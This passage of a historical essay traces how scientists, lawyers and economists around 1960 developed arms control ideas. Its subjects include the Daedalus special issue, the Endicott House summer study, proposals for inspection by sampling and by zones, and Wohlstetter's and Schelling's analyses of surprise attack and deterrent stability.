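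| Chemistry | Doty (smaller powers), Harrison Brown (tasks for a world without war) |
| Mathematics | Brennan (setting and goals) |
| Law | Bowie (basic requirements), Sohn (adjudication and enforcement), Larson (world law) |
| Political science | Kissinger (limited war), Fox (political and diplomatic prerequisites), Pool (public opinion) |
| Economics | Boulding (effects at home), Schelling (reciprocal measures) |
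| Psychology | Fromm (unilateral disarmament) |
| Journalism | Frye (earlier proposals), Davis (recent American policy making) |
| Chinese affairs | Barnett (including Communist China) |
| Elected office | Senator Humphrey (organisation of government) |

Seven of the twenty came from the natural sciences, engineering or mathematics, but some of them wrote about political and social questions. Doty, a chemist who edited a journal on polymers, wrote about the smaller powers, and Brown, a geochemist, wrote about what people should do in a world without war. The lawyers and political scientists mostly wrote on subjects closer to their own fields.

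All the authors were men. Few were economists, although economists would later contribute much to the theory of stability, and only one was a psychologist. No historian, military officer or specialist on the Soviet Union wrote an article. Seismology was also missing, although the test ban talks had run into trouble over seismic data a few months before. The May conference made up for some of these gaps, since Dinerstein and the colonels could at least criticise the drafts.

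Each article had a single author. Experts from different disciplines met on the board and at the conference, but each wrote about a separate part of the subject.

Wiesner told readers, as a recommendation, that nearly all the contributors had had an "intimate association" with the military or political side of the government during the previous decade. Wilson later used much the same fact to criticise the founders as representatives of the national security state. The contributors' notes largely support Wiesner's description. Teller directed the Livermore laboratory and advised the Air Force, Kissinger was a consultant to the Joint Chiefs' weapons evaluation group, and Kahn worked at RAND. However, the issue also included Fromm, who was active in peace groups that favoured unilateral disarmament, and few collections on military policy at the time could have included both him and Teller. The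 note on Boulding, another contributor, lists no government work.

The issue was also written from a deliberately American viewpoint. Holton's main reason was that any significant treaty would have to satisfy the government's own advisers and the Senate, and this requirement accounted for much of the issue's content and emphasis. He admitted that the disagreements would have been sharper if he had also invited authors from abroad. Six of the 21 people in the contributors' notes, including Kissinger, Teller and Sohn, were born outside the United States, but all of them worked there.

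In May Holton still planned to end the issue with short comments from foreign experts, which Weisskopf would edit. The possible commentators included Moch, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the UN secretary-general Dag Hammarskjöld, and at least three Soviet figures: the scientists Fedorov and Topchiev and the diplomat Tsarapkin. By the autumn Holton had postponed the comments to the next issue. The handbook therefore had hardly any direct account of Soviet thinking, a serious gap in a subject that depends on what each side expects of the other. Wright's bibliography did include a 1958 article by Topchiev. In Wright's summary, Topchiev thought that control without mutual trust was closer to reconnaissance, a search for the weak spots of "the eventual enemy".

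### The summer study

The summer study grew out of the Academy's Committee on the Technical Problems of Arms Limitation. The Academy's council had authorised the committee on 12 March 1958 on condition that it find outside funding, because the Academy had already committed its own funds for the year. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a ten-member subcommittee under Feld, including Brennan and the physicist David Frisch, did the detailed work.

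One of the committee's first products was a study that used only unclassified information to assess which countries could make a nuclear bomb. Three scientists, Davidon, Hohenemser and Kalkstein, found twelve countries technically able to start a nuclear weapons programme and eight more that lacked only enough scientists. Another six could probably afford a programme but were unlikely to succeed within four years. Daedalus printed a summary in the summer of 1959, well before the special issue.

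In the summer and autumn of 1960 the project held a series of meetings at Endicott House, an MIT estate near Boston. *From the Archives* (Boyd, 2022), an article by an Academy archivist, describes their purpose as discussing arms control and sharing data on technical and strategic problems that might prove important. Meetings were under way by 12 July, the date on a pencil sketch by someone called "Bing". Josephine Brewer, an Academy employee, kept the sketch, and her family later gave it to the Academy.

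Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, named some of the summer study's participants in *Endless Summer* (2012), published on Arms Control Wonk. His list includes Wiesner, the physicists Bethe, Feld and Weisskopf, the mathematician Brennan, the lawyer Sohn, the strategists Schelling and Rowen, and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist. The project had begun with "technical problems" in its name and mostly scientists in its working group, but by 1960 economists, lawyers and political scientists were participating fully.

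The Academy published the results cheaply as *Summer Study on Arms Control: Collected Papers*. The volume contains seminar notes, rough calculations, graphs, short papers and informal musings, and few people have seen it. Because much of it is notes on discussions, it shows the participants' reasoning better than the polished articles in *Daedalus* do. Krepon reproduced three extracts.

John Phelps, who had also been at the May conference, compared three possible futures. Complete disarmament might produce a situation that the United States could hardly control. An arms race without any agreement might become stable for a time, but nobody could depend on that. He therefore preferred to stabilise deterrence through arms control. He wanted each side to have forces that could strike second, with a "punitive, not suicidal capability". He presumably meant forces large enough to make an attacker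 regret the attack, but not so large that using them would destroy everyone.

Schelling said that the arms race may have no limit if each side tries to build enough to destroy the other's forces in a first strike, but that it may level off if each builds only forces for retaliation. Suppose, for example, that a country needs two missiles to be sure of destroying one of its opponent's. If it faces 100 missiles, it needs 200, its opponent then needs 400, and neither can stop. But if each country wants only 100 missiles that can survive an attack, and can hide them in submarines, it can stop at 100 however many the other side builds.

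Schelling concluded from this that negotiators should first ask whether the two governments could agree to damp down the arms race and try to understand each other's programmes, rather than spend all their effort on finding the ideal number of weapons for each side. This is difficult because a government has to recognise which kind of force its opponent is building, which was the problem with the Thor missiles in Britain.

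The third extract is by Roger Fisher, a Harvard lawyer, who questioned whether restraints had to be precise. The common law deliberately leaves offences such as disorderly conduct vague, and he thought this made the rules more effective. Similarly, a country could create a norm by behaving consistently, without stating the rule. If most countries followed it, the restraint would tend to become custom. A government that broke it would then face, to a lesser degree, some of the same consequences abroad and the same inhibitions at home as one that broke a binding rule.

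Fisher's argument gave a legal basis to what Brennan called tacit arms control. The analogy has a weak point, because a court can decide what counts as disorderly conduct, but no court could make such a ruling for the nuclear powers. It works best for conduct that everyone can recognize, such as the use of gas in war, where the rule needs no interpretation. It works less well for a limit on missile numbers, because a vague rule would give inspectors nothing definite to check.

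### Which books came from which project

Krepon wrote in 2012 that two of his favourite books on arms control had "gestated" in the summer study: *Strategy and Arms Control* by Schelling and Halperin (1961), and the large collection that Brennan edited. He was right about the first, since Schelling and Halperin acknowledged that it was based on discussions at the study. *Arms Reduction* (1961), also published by the Twentieth Century Fund, was based on those discussions too.

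Brennan's collection, *Arms control, disarmament, and national security* (1961), came from the Daedalus issue. Library cataloguers describe it as "based on a special issue (fall 1960) of Daedalus", and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security* gives the same account. The dates fit, since Holton had most of the drafts by 25 May and the authors had already discussed them at the May conference, before the meetings at Endicott House that summer.

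Krepon went further in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), describing the Daedalus issue as a product of the summer's deliberations. He also noted that Brennan listed only two women among the participants, Nancy Hoepli and the Cornell physicist Miriam Salpeter. Holton thanked neither of them for help at the May conference, and the only woman he named was Betty Goetz. Holton did not list everyone, but the difference is what one would expect if the two meetings were separate.

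The confusion is understandable because the Academy sponsored both projects in the same year and the same area. Of the nine summer participants Krepon named, five wrote for Daedalus, and a sixth, Rowen, had commented on the drafts. Brennan edited the issue, took part in the summer study and helped Schelling and Halperin with their book. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' own summary of its work since 1960, *Arms Control Projects*, also blurs the distinction by describing a single "program of conferences and studies" that led to the issue, which President Kennedy later called the "Bible" on the subject.

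The projects were organised independently, but ideas probably moved between them. Several authors were still revising their articles after the May conference, and some of them then spent part of the summer at Endicott House. The discussions there could well have influenced the final versions, though the issue was already under way by then.

### The Harvard–MIT seminar

That autumn Harvard and MIT started a Joint Arms Control Seminar, where the participants could meet regularly during the academic year and Schelling and Halperin tried out their chapters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Halperin was then a 22-year-old research associate at Harvard's Center for International Affairs. He had gone to Yale to study nuclear strategy, but the professors he wanted to work with had left. Schelling met him while visiting to give a talk and brought him to Harvard.

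According to Arms Control Wonk, Halperin badgered Schelling to write a primer with him that would give an overview of the subject, instead of more detailed essays on its parts. The twenty separate articles in Daedalus could not provide that overview. Schelling was an economist and Halperin a political scientist, and a mathematician assisted them.

In Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, the historian David Atkinson listed among the other members McGeorge Bundy, the Harvard dean who had helped to found the Center; the economic historian Walt Rostow of MIT; the economist Carl Kaysen; the lawyer Abram Chayes; and Rowen. All five took important posts under Kennedy a few months later, and Bundy became his national security adviser.

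Schelling recalled that officials in the new administration had the book within two weeks of the inauguration on 20 January 1961. An archive holds a version by Schelling and Halperin dated 5 February, sixteen days after the inauguration, so he was at most slightly wrong. The officials probably read a typescript.

Atkinson considers this an unusually clear case of academic research influencing a president's administration. It clearly shows access to the administration, but influence is harder to establish because many of these officials had discussed the chapters while Schelling and Halperin were writing them. The officials may have influenced the book as much as it influenced them.

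Students were slower than officials to take up the subject. In the spring of 1960, only two students officially registered for Schelling's Harvard graduate seminar on economics and national security. The next year fourteen did, according to the university's annual reports (Collier, *Harvard. Course Outline and Readings for Economics and National Security. Schelling, 1960*). The joint seminar long outlasted the circumstances that produced it. In December 1974, five of its faculty members, including Schelling, told an audience of about 80 in Cambridge that nuclear war was likely within 25 years unless the superpowers gave up the arms race and worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons (Burns, 1974, *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War*).

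## Inspection: the work of physicists and lawyers

When arms control became a shared subject, natural scientists took on most of the work on inspection. They understood reactors, missiles and radar, and some of them had already spent two years on the detection of nuclear tests. *Jerome Bert Wiesner* (Smullin, 2000), however, describes a meeting of the president's science advisers in Puerto Rico at which Herbert York objected that a test ban was a political and strategic matter, unsuitable for a group made up only of scientists. Wiesner told him afterwards that there was nobody else to do it. Yet in a 1960 speech Wiesner called himself an example of what was wrong with the American approach, because he had come to arms control from weapons work with "all the biases, prejudices, and skepticism" this involved.

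### Feld's three classes of inspection

In Daedalus, Feld divided the methods of inspection into physical, records and nonphysical.

Physical inspection examines an activity or the traces it leaves. Inspectors on the ground could watch harbours, airfields and railway centres for unusual movements, and check that declared factories made only what a treaty allowed. Aircraft, and soon satellites, could photograph military sites, while radar could track missile launches. Nuclear work is especially easy to detect this way because nearly all of it leaves radioactive residue, and instruments could already register the decay of a single atom. Germ weapons are harder to detect, since a government can develop them in ordinary laboratories. But it might have to immunise its own population before using them, which inspectors could notice.

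Feld also suggested using underwater listening devices at major ports and straits to count missile submarines, which Kistiakowsky had seen no way to monitor. Inspectors could then enforce a limit on their number without learning where each one was, so the submarines would still be safe from a surprise attack.

Records inspection uses budgets, inventories and production accounts. Accountants could compare a factory's output with its raw materials, or look for spending that no declared programme explained. Feld thought this would work well for monitoring production after an agreement came into force. But he conceded that a government could hide very large sums, as the United States had done with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Most experience with these methods came from Western countries, whose records were easier to obtain.

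Nonphysical inspection relies on what people know. Feld credited the idea to an unpublished 1956 memorandum by Lewis Bohn, who called it "psychological inspection". Ordinary citizens might report violations if they had a safe way to reach the inspectors. Inspectors might also question the scientists and officials most likely to know of a secret programme. Feld listed lie detectors, drugs and hypnosis among the techniques worth studying, though he insisted on constitutional limits and civilised conduct. A less alarming proposal was a census of specialists. If many of a country's rocket engineers disappeared from ordinary work, inspectors would ask where they had gone. A government could evade the census by recruiting students before anyone in the profession knew them, so it would have to cover university records too.

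The fullest published study of these methods was *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), a collection of eighteen papers edited by Seymour Melman. Some of its contributors formed "evasion teams" and worked out how they would cheat. Melman concluded that combining many methods could make a significant evasion very unlikely. Feld admired the study but pointed out that this conclusion assumed citizens would inform on their own governments, and that the contributors had used the United States as their model country. Reporting a hidden missile would have been much riskier for a Soviet citizen than for an American, so informants were least dependable in the Soviet Union, the country that most worried American planners.

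### Hidden stockpiles and secret research

Feld turned to people because he thought physical and records inspection could not solve two problems. One was Moch's problem of bombs hidden before inspectors arrived. The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955) quotes the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn making the same point five years earlier: "you can't inspect the past." Sohn proposed a United Nations police force with enough atomic weapons to counterbalance any the great powers had hidden.

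Inspectors could narrow the uncertainty about how much fissile material a country had already made. They could estimate a reactor's plutonium production from its design and heat output. Mining and ore-processing records show how much uranium went into the plants, and chemical analysis of the waste gives a further estimate. The error grows with the amount of material and the years of uninspected production. Feld had heard from apparently reliable sources that the Soviet Union could hide enough material for between 50 and 500 large thermonuclear bombs, with little chance of discovery. Most of the evidence was classified, so few readers could judge this range, and he wanted the government to publish its upper limit. Hidden missiles worried him less because they were large, countries had been making them for only a few years, and their many specialised parts gave inspectors more places to look.

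Feld also worried about secret research, since a sudden breakthrough could give one country a decisive advantage under almost any treaty. "How does one predict the unknown?" he asked. He thought the census of specialists offered the best hope, but serious inspection would require an end to secrecy in all research, including industrial research. Wiesner was less worried. He argued that scientific inventions tend to appear in several countries at about the same time, and that a new weapon is not a serious threat until a country has developed, tested and produced it, usually in quantity. The atomic bomb doesn't fit this argument well, because the United States had developed it in secret and used only two.

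### How force levels change what inspectors must find

Wiesner proposed living with the stockpile problem by letting countries keep some forces as insurance against failures of inspection. He argued that how good inspection had to be depended on what forces an agreement left in place. Twenty hidden missiles could let a country dictate to others that had disarmed completely, but they would make little difference against an opponent that openly kept 200 well-protected missiles. It followed that "the better the inspection the smaller the deterrent force required".

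Wiesner supported this with simple arithmetic. If one missile has an even chance of destroying a target, two have a 75 per cent chance, three 87.5 per cent and four about 94 per cent. Each additional missile adds less, so an attacker who wants to destroy nearly everything needs a great many. Wiesner imagined 200 missiles in concrete shelters that could withstand a blast pressure of 300 pounds per square inch. An attacker whose missiles had a median error of one mile would need 1,000 of them for a 90 per cent chance of leaving only 10 of the 200 intact. If the attacker was also permitted 200 missiles, it would have to hide another 800, and Wiesner thought that even a modest inspection effort would detect so large a programme.

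Wiesner told readers to hold such calculations "in considerable suspicion", because missile accuracy was hard to learn and likely to change. The results depend heavily on accuracy, even with his own figures. He wrote that a five-megaton bomb produces a pressure of 300 pounds at 0.7 miles. If missiles scatter around their targets in a bell curve, 1,000 of these bombs with a one-mile error would leave about 37 of the 200 missiles intact, so he must have had a larger bomb in mind. With a half-mile error, 400 would leave about 13. A cheating government would then have to hide only 200 missiles instead of 800, so inspection would have to be much better.

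Wiesner avoided firm proposals for the size of the permitted force, but he suggested starting with 100 to 400 large nuclear weapons and the missiles or aircraft to carry them. Elsewhere he gave a range of 200 to 500 missiles. He cited separate Army and Navy studies that found 200 relatively secure missiles sufficient even without an agreement. The right number depended partly on one's view of the Soviet leaders. Some analysts believed these leaders would sacrifice a third of their population for world domination, in which case one or two hundred American missiles would have to survive an attack. Wiesner considered this view extreme. He thought a much smaller force would deter the Soviet leaders and also reduce the danger of accidental war.

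If the Soviet Union could hide as many as 500 bombs, its secret stockpile might be larger than the whole permitted force. Wiesner answered this objection by proposing to control bombs and missiles together. A hidden bomb is much less dangerous without a missile or aircraft to carry it, so careful control of these could make up for poor control of bombs. He would also have allowed nuclear weapons only for retaliation, because air defence and battlefield use would require so many that a government could easily divert some to a surprise attack. He wanted to ban effective missile defences too, since they could stop the few missiles left to retaliate with after an attack.

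Wiesner's scheme also addressed the Soviet government's fear that inspectors would find its missile bases while both sides were still armed, and Western governments' fear of hidden Soviet weapons. The two sides could start with larger forces and little inspection, then cut the forces as inspection improved. For the first few years, surplus weapons could go into supervised depots, and their owners could take them back if the agreement failed. The countries would create an international security force and give up their remaining nuclear weapons only later. Wiesner was planning as a control engineer, making each step depend on the results of the one before.

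### Searching only part of a country

Wiesner also pointed out that inspectors need not find every hidden missile. If a country has hidden a substantial number, finding one or a few is enough to expose it. Inspectors can therefore search a random sample of the country instead of all of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how well this can work. Suppose a treaty bans missiles, and inspectors search a randomly chosen tenth of the country and find everything hidden there. Each missile has a 0.9 chance of escaping detection. If the government has hidden *k* missiles, each placed independently of the others, the chance that all of them escape is 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. The table also shows what happens if inspectors overlook half the missiles in the area they search, or if the government puts all its missiles in one place.

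| Hidden missiles | Placed independently | Placed independently, half overlooked | All in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 10% |

The last column shows the effect of clustering. The formula assumes that each missile is hidden independently of the others, but 50 missiles in one forest are either all inside the search area or all outside it. The chance of finding any missiles then depends on the number of hiding places. A government that wants to cheat therefore has good reason to use as few of them as possible, though it could lose the whole force in a single search.

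Feld saw that inspection is a different kind of problem when the opponent reacts to it. Checking declared factories was like quality control in industry, which had standard methods. Searching for secret sites in a country whose officials might be helping to hide them had hardly been studied, and he thought it would need game theory. For example, inspectors who caught a government cheating would have to decide whether to tell it or keep quiet and learn more.

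*Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982) summarises a more optimistic example that Feld gave in 1968. Inspectors visit five of 200 missile sites at random and have a 50 per cent chance of uncovering a missile at any given site. The chance of missing a violation is then 3 per cent. But this figure is one half to the fifth power, so it holds only if every site they visit hides a missile. If only a tenth of the sites do, the chance of missing the violation is about 77 per cent. Feld warned that truly random visits would be hard to achieve against a government trying to hide something. By 1965 the research firm Mathematica had produced ten papers on such problems for the American government, including models of how inspectors should use a limited number of visits.

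### Sohn's plan to open a country zone by zone

Lawyers became involved because inspection needed rules on who would choose the area to search and what the inspected country could demand in return. In November 1959 Sohn wrote a private memorandum called "Territorial Disarmament", which Wiesner used in his own plan. The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control* reports that Sohn explained the scheme to students in 1961. Each country would distribute its arms among ten equal territories, and the other side would choose one for complete disarmament under full control.

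The plan works much like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. A government that put most of its missiles in one region could lose them all if the other side chose that region first, so it would do better to spread them evenly. Crawford and colleagues describe the procedure in a published version of the plan. Before the choice, each government would submit a list of its total forces and the totals for each region. Inspectors at the borders between regions, and at the main roads, railways and airfields, would stop the government from moving weapons at the last minute. The government would then give a detailed list for the chosen region, and the inspectors would check it and supervise the disarmament. Another region would be opened to inspection at each later stage.

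The plan also reduces the problem of clustering. If a government hides all its missiles in one zone and cannot move them, inspectors who search one new zone at a time have a 10 per cent chance of finding them in the first zone and a 50 per cent chance by the fifth. By the tenth, they are certain to have searched the right zone. Sohn gave up some early assurance to protect the secrecy of Soviet bases, and regained it as disarmament went on.

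In 1962 Sohn worked out several variations. In one, the inspected country would clear the chosen zone itself before inspectors entered, so they would never see its weapons in place. In another, reported by Crawford and colleagues, a country would keep a set number of missiles in every zone and have perhaps a month to destroy the rest. Inspectors would then number the permitted missiles, possibly with a radioactive paint that nobody could copy, and any unnumbered missile would be evidence of a violation. This version suited Wiesner's plan especially well because it left each side with a deterrent throughout.

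The American government took up the basic idea. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), an outline treaty for general and complete disarmament, tied the extent of inspection to the amount of disarmament and the risk from violations, and offered inspection by zones as an example. But zones on land don't cover submarines at sea, and the border controls would need many inspectors. Crawford and colleagues thought the approach was a serious attempt at compromise, but perhaps too complex for governments to adopt with enthusiasm.

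### Friction and the courts

Complexity was also one of Feld's main concerns. He warned that each addition to a system of controls gave the two sides something else to quarrel over, so controls meant to reduce tension could increase it. His example was the American plan of 1946 for international ownership of the atomic industry. He called it a perfect technical solution that was useless because it took too little account of politics, economics and psychology. Feld preferred to give inspectors some constructive duties as well, so that the host country would benefit from their presence. He also favoured arrangements in which each country would gain more by proving its compliance than by cheating.

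Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, argued that the search for a foolproof treaty that spelled out every inspection measure made the problem look almost insurmountable. Sohn, a lawyer, agreed that no treaty could foresee every difficulty, but he thought governments that distrusted each other should write as much as possible into the treaty and let a court decide the rest.

Sohn expected most disputes to arise between a government and the international organisation that employed the inspectors. If a nuclear power plant turned inspectors away, the government might argue that the treaty did not cover the plant, that the inspectors had used up their visits for the year, or that they had applied through the wrong channels. If the organisation asked a government to disband a paramilitary unit, the government might reply that the unit was a training camp for athletes. Sohn argued that the treaty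 would be ineffective if each country could settle such questions for itself.

The International Court of Justice was not an obvious choice, because only two of its fifteen judges came from Communist countries. Sohn considered a special chamber of two Western, two Communist and three neutral judges. He also sketched a separate system of eight regional courts that could act quickly on the spot, with an appeal court divided equally among the three groups. These courts would restrain the inspectors as well as the governments. For visits beyond an agreed quota, inspectors would have to show reasonable cause for suspicion, much as police must to obtain a warrant. A company could seek compensation if an inspector revealed its industrial secrets.

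New technology could make a treaty obsolete, as the test-ban talks had shown. Sohn therefore wanted a quick way to amend the technical provisions. An amendment would take effect without ratification by each country if the court found it compatible with the treaty's basic aims and the organisation's assembly approved it by a two-thirds vote that included most of the principal powers. If the amendment failed, the court could release countries from obligations that inspectors could no longer properly check.

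Punishments would start small, because Sohn did not want to treat every violation as the deliberate act of a government. The organisation would first ask the government to stop the person or company responsible. If the government refused to comply with a ruling, other countries could cut off its trade and freeze its assets, though Sohn doubted that this would work against a superpower. As a last resort, they could cancel the treaty and rearm if the court agreed that the violation justified it. This is the weakest part of his scheme, since a superpower that defied the court would face much the same response as if there were no court. But the court could prevent a government from using a trivial violation as an excuse to withdraw. Sohn would also have let threatened countries take emergency measures during the proceedings, and the missiles they kept under a plan like Wiesner's would give the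 judges more time.

### Teller's case for openness

A court needs evidence, and Teller doubted that inspectors would find enough. Muffled nuclear tests were so hard to detect that he was convinced inspectors would have to look for the preparations instead, which was intelligence work. American intelligence had failed to predict the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bomb tests, and other governments might not believe evidence from spies anyway. He also complained that researchers treated detection as if concealment would not improve. By his estimate, the United States had spent about $20 million on detecting tests and only $3 million on hiding them, yet concealment had advanced much faster. Feld also wanted research to cover both detection and concealment.

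Teller took up a proposal by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had argued towards the end of the war and for years afterwards that countries should abandon secrecy and discuss scientific discoveries freely. If international law could guarantee this freedom, Teller wrote, countries would find it extremely difficult to develop new weapons in secret, and the production and deployment of such weapons might become known too. He recommended that the United States gradually give up all secrecy about technical and scientific facts and press other countries to do the same.

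Teller argued that secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union from building the most powerful weapons, but had slowed American work, made the allies duplicate one another's research and kept the public from discussing weapons properly. The obvious objection is that publishing nuclear facts would help more countries build bombs. Teller replied that the knowledge would spread anyway, and that the difficult step was making the plutonium or its equivalent, which would be easier to monitor in an open world. That answer is reasonable if every country opens up, but if only some do, the others gain the knowledge without having to reveal their plants.

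Teller admitted that his proposal required the Soviet Union to stop being a police state, and that this change alone might remove the main cause of world tension. The proposal therefore put arms control far in the future, which suited Teller because he wanted nuclear testing to continue. Feld and Wiesner wanted arms control much sooner, but they also thought that secret weapons research could be controlled only if research was open. They disagreed with Teller about the order. Wiesner expected countries to give up military secrecy once they had largely disarmed, while Teller thought that openness had to come first.

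## Stability: the work of economists and strategists

Wiesner's plan would have left each country with a few hundred missiles for some years. Whether these forces would keep the peace depended on what each government expected the other to do, and economists and strategists did most of the work on that question. They first had to ask how many weapons would survive a surprise attack.

### Wohlstetter and the vulnerable bombers

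In the late 1950s most Western writers on defence assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would hardly dare to attack each other. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared them to two scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter (1959), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that the balance was precarious. He directed RAND's research on strategic air power and had advised the American delegation at the surprise attack conference. He wrote that a country deters an attack only if it could still strike back after being hit, so planners should count the weapons that would survive.

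The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the United States only ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs, a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the Americans spread the bombers over ten sites, in shelters that could survive any explosion unless they were inside its crater, he argued, each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving. He did not show his working, but the figure is plausible. With 1,000 missiles aimed at each bomber, each missile would need only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying it to produce those odds.

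Surviving the attack was only one of six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear.

| Hurdle | Wohlstetter's example |
|---|---|
| Operate safely and affordably in peacetime | Trucks carrying missiles along European roads would alarm the allies |
| Survive the attack | Many people believed a third of the bombers were always in the air, but each flew about 4 per cent of the time |
| Decide to retaliate and send the order | An enemy could jam radio links to submarines or destroy command centres |
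| Reach enemy territory | Most American bombers could not do so without overseas bases |
| Get past the defences | Small missiles such as Polaris could carry few decoys |
| Destroy the target | Five half-megaton weapons could kill half of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but good shelters raised the number to about 60 |

A weapon has to clear every hurdle, so moderate losses at each one combine into a large total loss. If 70 per cent of the remaining weapons got past each of the last five hurdles, for example, only 17 per cent of the force would destroy their targets. Wohlstetter found no weapon that was best in every respect, and he recommended a mixture.

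Thomas Schelling compared two vulnerable forces to gunfighters in a western. If each can destroy the other by shooting first, and neither can expect to survive otherwise, waiting is extremely risky. Well-protected forces remove the pressure to strike first and give both governments time to guard against accidents.

Wohlstetter showed more convincingly that a surprise attack could succeed than that Soviet leaders would want to try one. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and that its leaders might one day fear a revolt in Eastern Europe more than a nuclear war. This was possible, but he had no evidence that they thought this way. Secrecy also made his numbers hard to check. In 1956 the British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate, had published a reassuring analysis that assumed hydrogen bombs were too large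 for intercontinental missiles. The assumption was wrong, but the facts were secret at the time.

### The fear of being second

Wohlstetter mainly considered a deliberate attack by a government that expected to gain from it, while Schelling was more interested in a war that neither side wanted. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" as each side came to fear the other's fear, even if both were rational players who understood their predicament.

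A simple game shows how it could. Two countries each decide whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from the period.

| Outcome for a country | Exposed forces | Protected forces |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes and the other waits | −20 | −80 |
| It waits and the other strikes | −100 | −90 |
| Both strike | −60 | −85 |

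Let *q* be the chance that the other country strikes. With exposed forces, a country that strikes can expect −20(1 − *q*) − 60*q*, which simplifies to −20 − 40*q*. If it waits, it can expect −100*q*. Striking is the better choice when 60*q* is greater than 20, or when *q* exceeds one third. A government that prefers peace to any war, even one it starts, would therefore attack if it saw a 40 per cent chance of being attacked.

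With protected forces, striking yields −80 − 5*q* and waiting yields −90*q*. Striking is now better only if 85*q* is greater than 80, so *q* has to exceed about 94 per cent. Both governments still strike if each is certain that the other will, but a moderate suspicion is no longer enough.

The figure that changes most is the loss from striking first, which rises from 20 to 80 because the victim can now retaliate. That loss depends on how well the *other* country protects its missiles. It follows directly from the theory that the United States had a reason to want Soviet missiles in concrete shelters, an odd conclusion for a military planner.

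The game also shows when the fear of attack grows. If both governments know all the payoffs and each sees a 20 per cent risk, both wait and the fear does not grow. Suppose instead that neither knows what sort of government it faces. There is a 20 per cent chance that the other is aggressive and will strike anyway, a 30 per cent chance that it is nervous and will strike if it sees a risk above 15 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance that it is calm and follows the one-third rule. A nervous government strikes because it sees a 20 per cent risk from an aggressive opponent. A calm government must add the 30 per cent chance that its opponent is nervous, which raises its estimate to 50 per cent, so it strikes too. All three kinds attack, though only the aggressive kind wanted war. With protected forces, the calm government would still wait.

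### Why more missiles can be safer

Disarmament negotiators generally assumed that fewer weapons were better. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that concern about surprise attack could lead to "a downright reversal" of this view. His example was a limit on missiles, which he judged by how many would survive a first strike by the other side.

Suppose a country needs 50 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one protected missile. The next table, again with invented numbers, compares three limits, each the same for both sides.

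| Missiles allowed on each side | Left after the other side fires all of its missiles | Missiles needed to reduce them to 50 | Missiles a cheater would have to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| 400 | 200 | 1,200 | 800 |

At the lowest limit, either side can bring the other down to the bare minimum without cheating. At the highest limit, a government would have to hide 800 missiles to do this, and inspectors would probably find some of them. By contrast, 400 bombers parked on 20 airfields would be a tempting target, because an attacker whose missiles each had an even chance of destroying an airfield could reduce the bombers to 50 with only 60 missiles.

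The advantage of larger numbers depends on each missile carrying one warhead. If each carried three, 200 missiles could reduce an opponent's 200 to 25. A high limit also means more destruction if deterrence fails, and more weapons that could go off by accident. This was one of Wiesner's reasons for wanting the smallest force that would be safe.

### Restraint without a treaty

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of his Daedalus essay, Schelling (2005) drew practical proposals from these ideas. He described arms control as military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely or less violent, which did not require trust. Ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass, and Schelling thought two retaliatory forces worked similarly, with each country's population as the hostage. Weapons that could destroy cities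 but not missiles were therefore safer in one respect, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first. He admitted that this conclusion would shake traditional supporters of disarmament.

Much of this collaboration could be tacit. By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty, and each side expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Schelling counted this as arms control. He also thought that American bombers on patrol kept to lines that the Russians could recognise, and that neither side jammed the other's military communications or assassinated its leaders. No one had negotiated these restraints, and some contradicted official policy. For example, both governments often denied that they could fight a serious limited war without nuclear weapons, but Schelling thought they might well do so.

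Because the two sides had to recognise such limits without discussing them, he argued, the limits had to be simple, such as a river, a parallel of latitude or the difference between supplying weapons and sending troops. "No nuclear weapons" is a clear rule, but each side could interpret "only small ones against military targets" differently. For the same reason, he expected a complete halt in testing to last longer than one that allowed certain sizes of bomb. The halt ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. This was a serious setback for his best example, although the halt had lasted almost three years without a signed agreement.

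Tacit restraint also requires each government to make its intentions clear through what it builds. If the United States spent more on missile submarines because they could wait out a crisis, the Russians might see only a larger American force. Schelling wanted the government to explain this purpose in its budget debates, where the Russians would notice it, and to choose patrol routes that were visibly poor for a surprise attack. His approach differed most from Sohn's in requiring both sides to understand an unwritten arrangement, since a treaty can work even if they accept the same words for different reasons.

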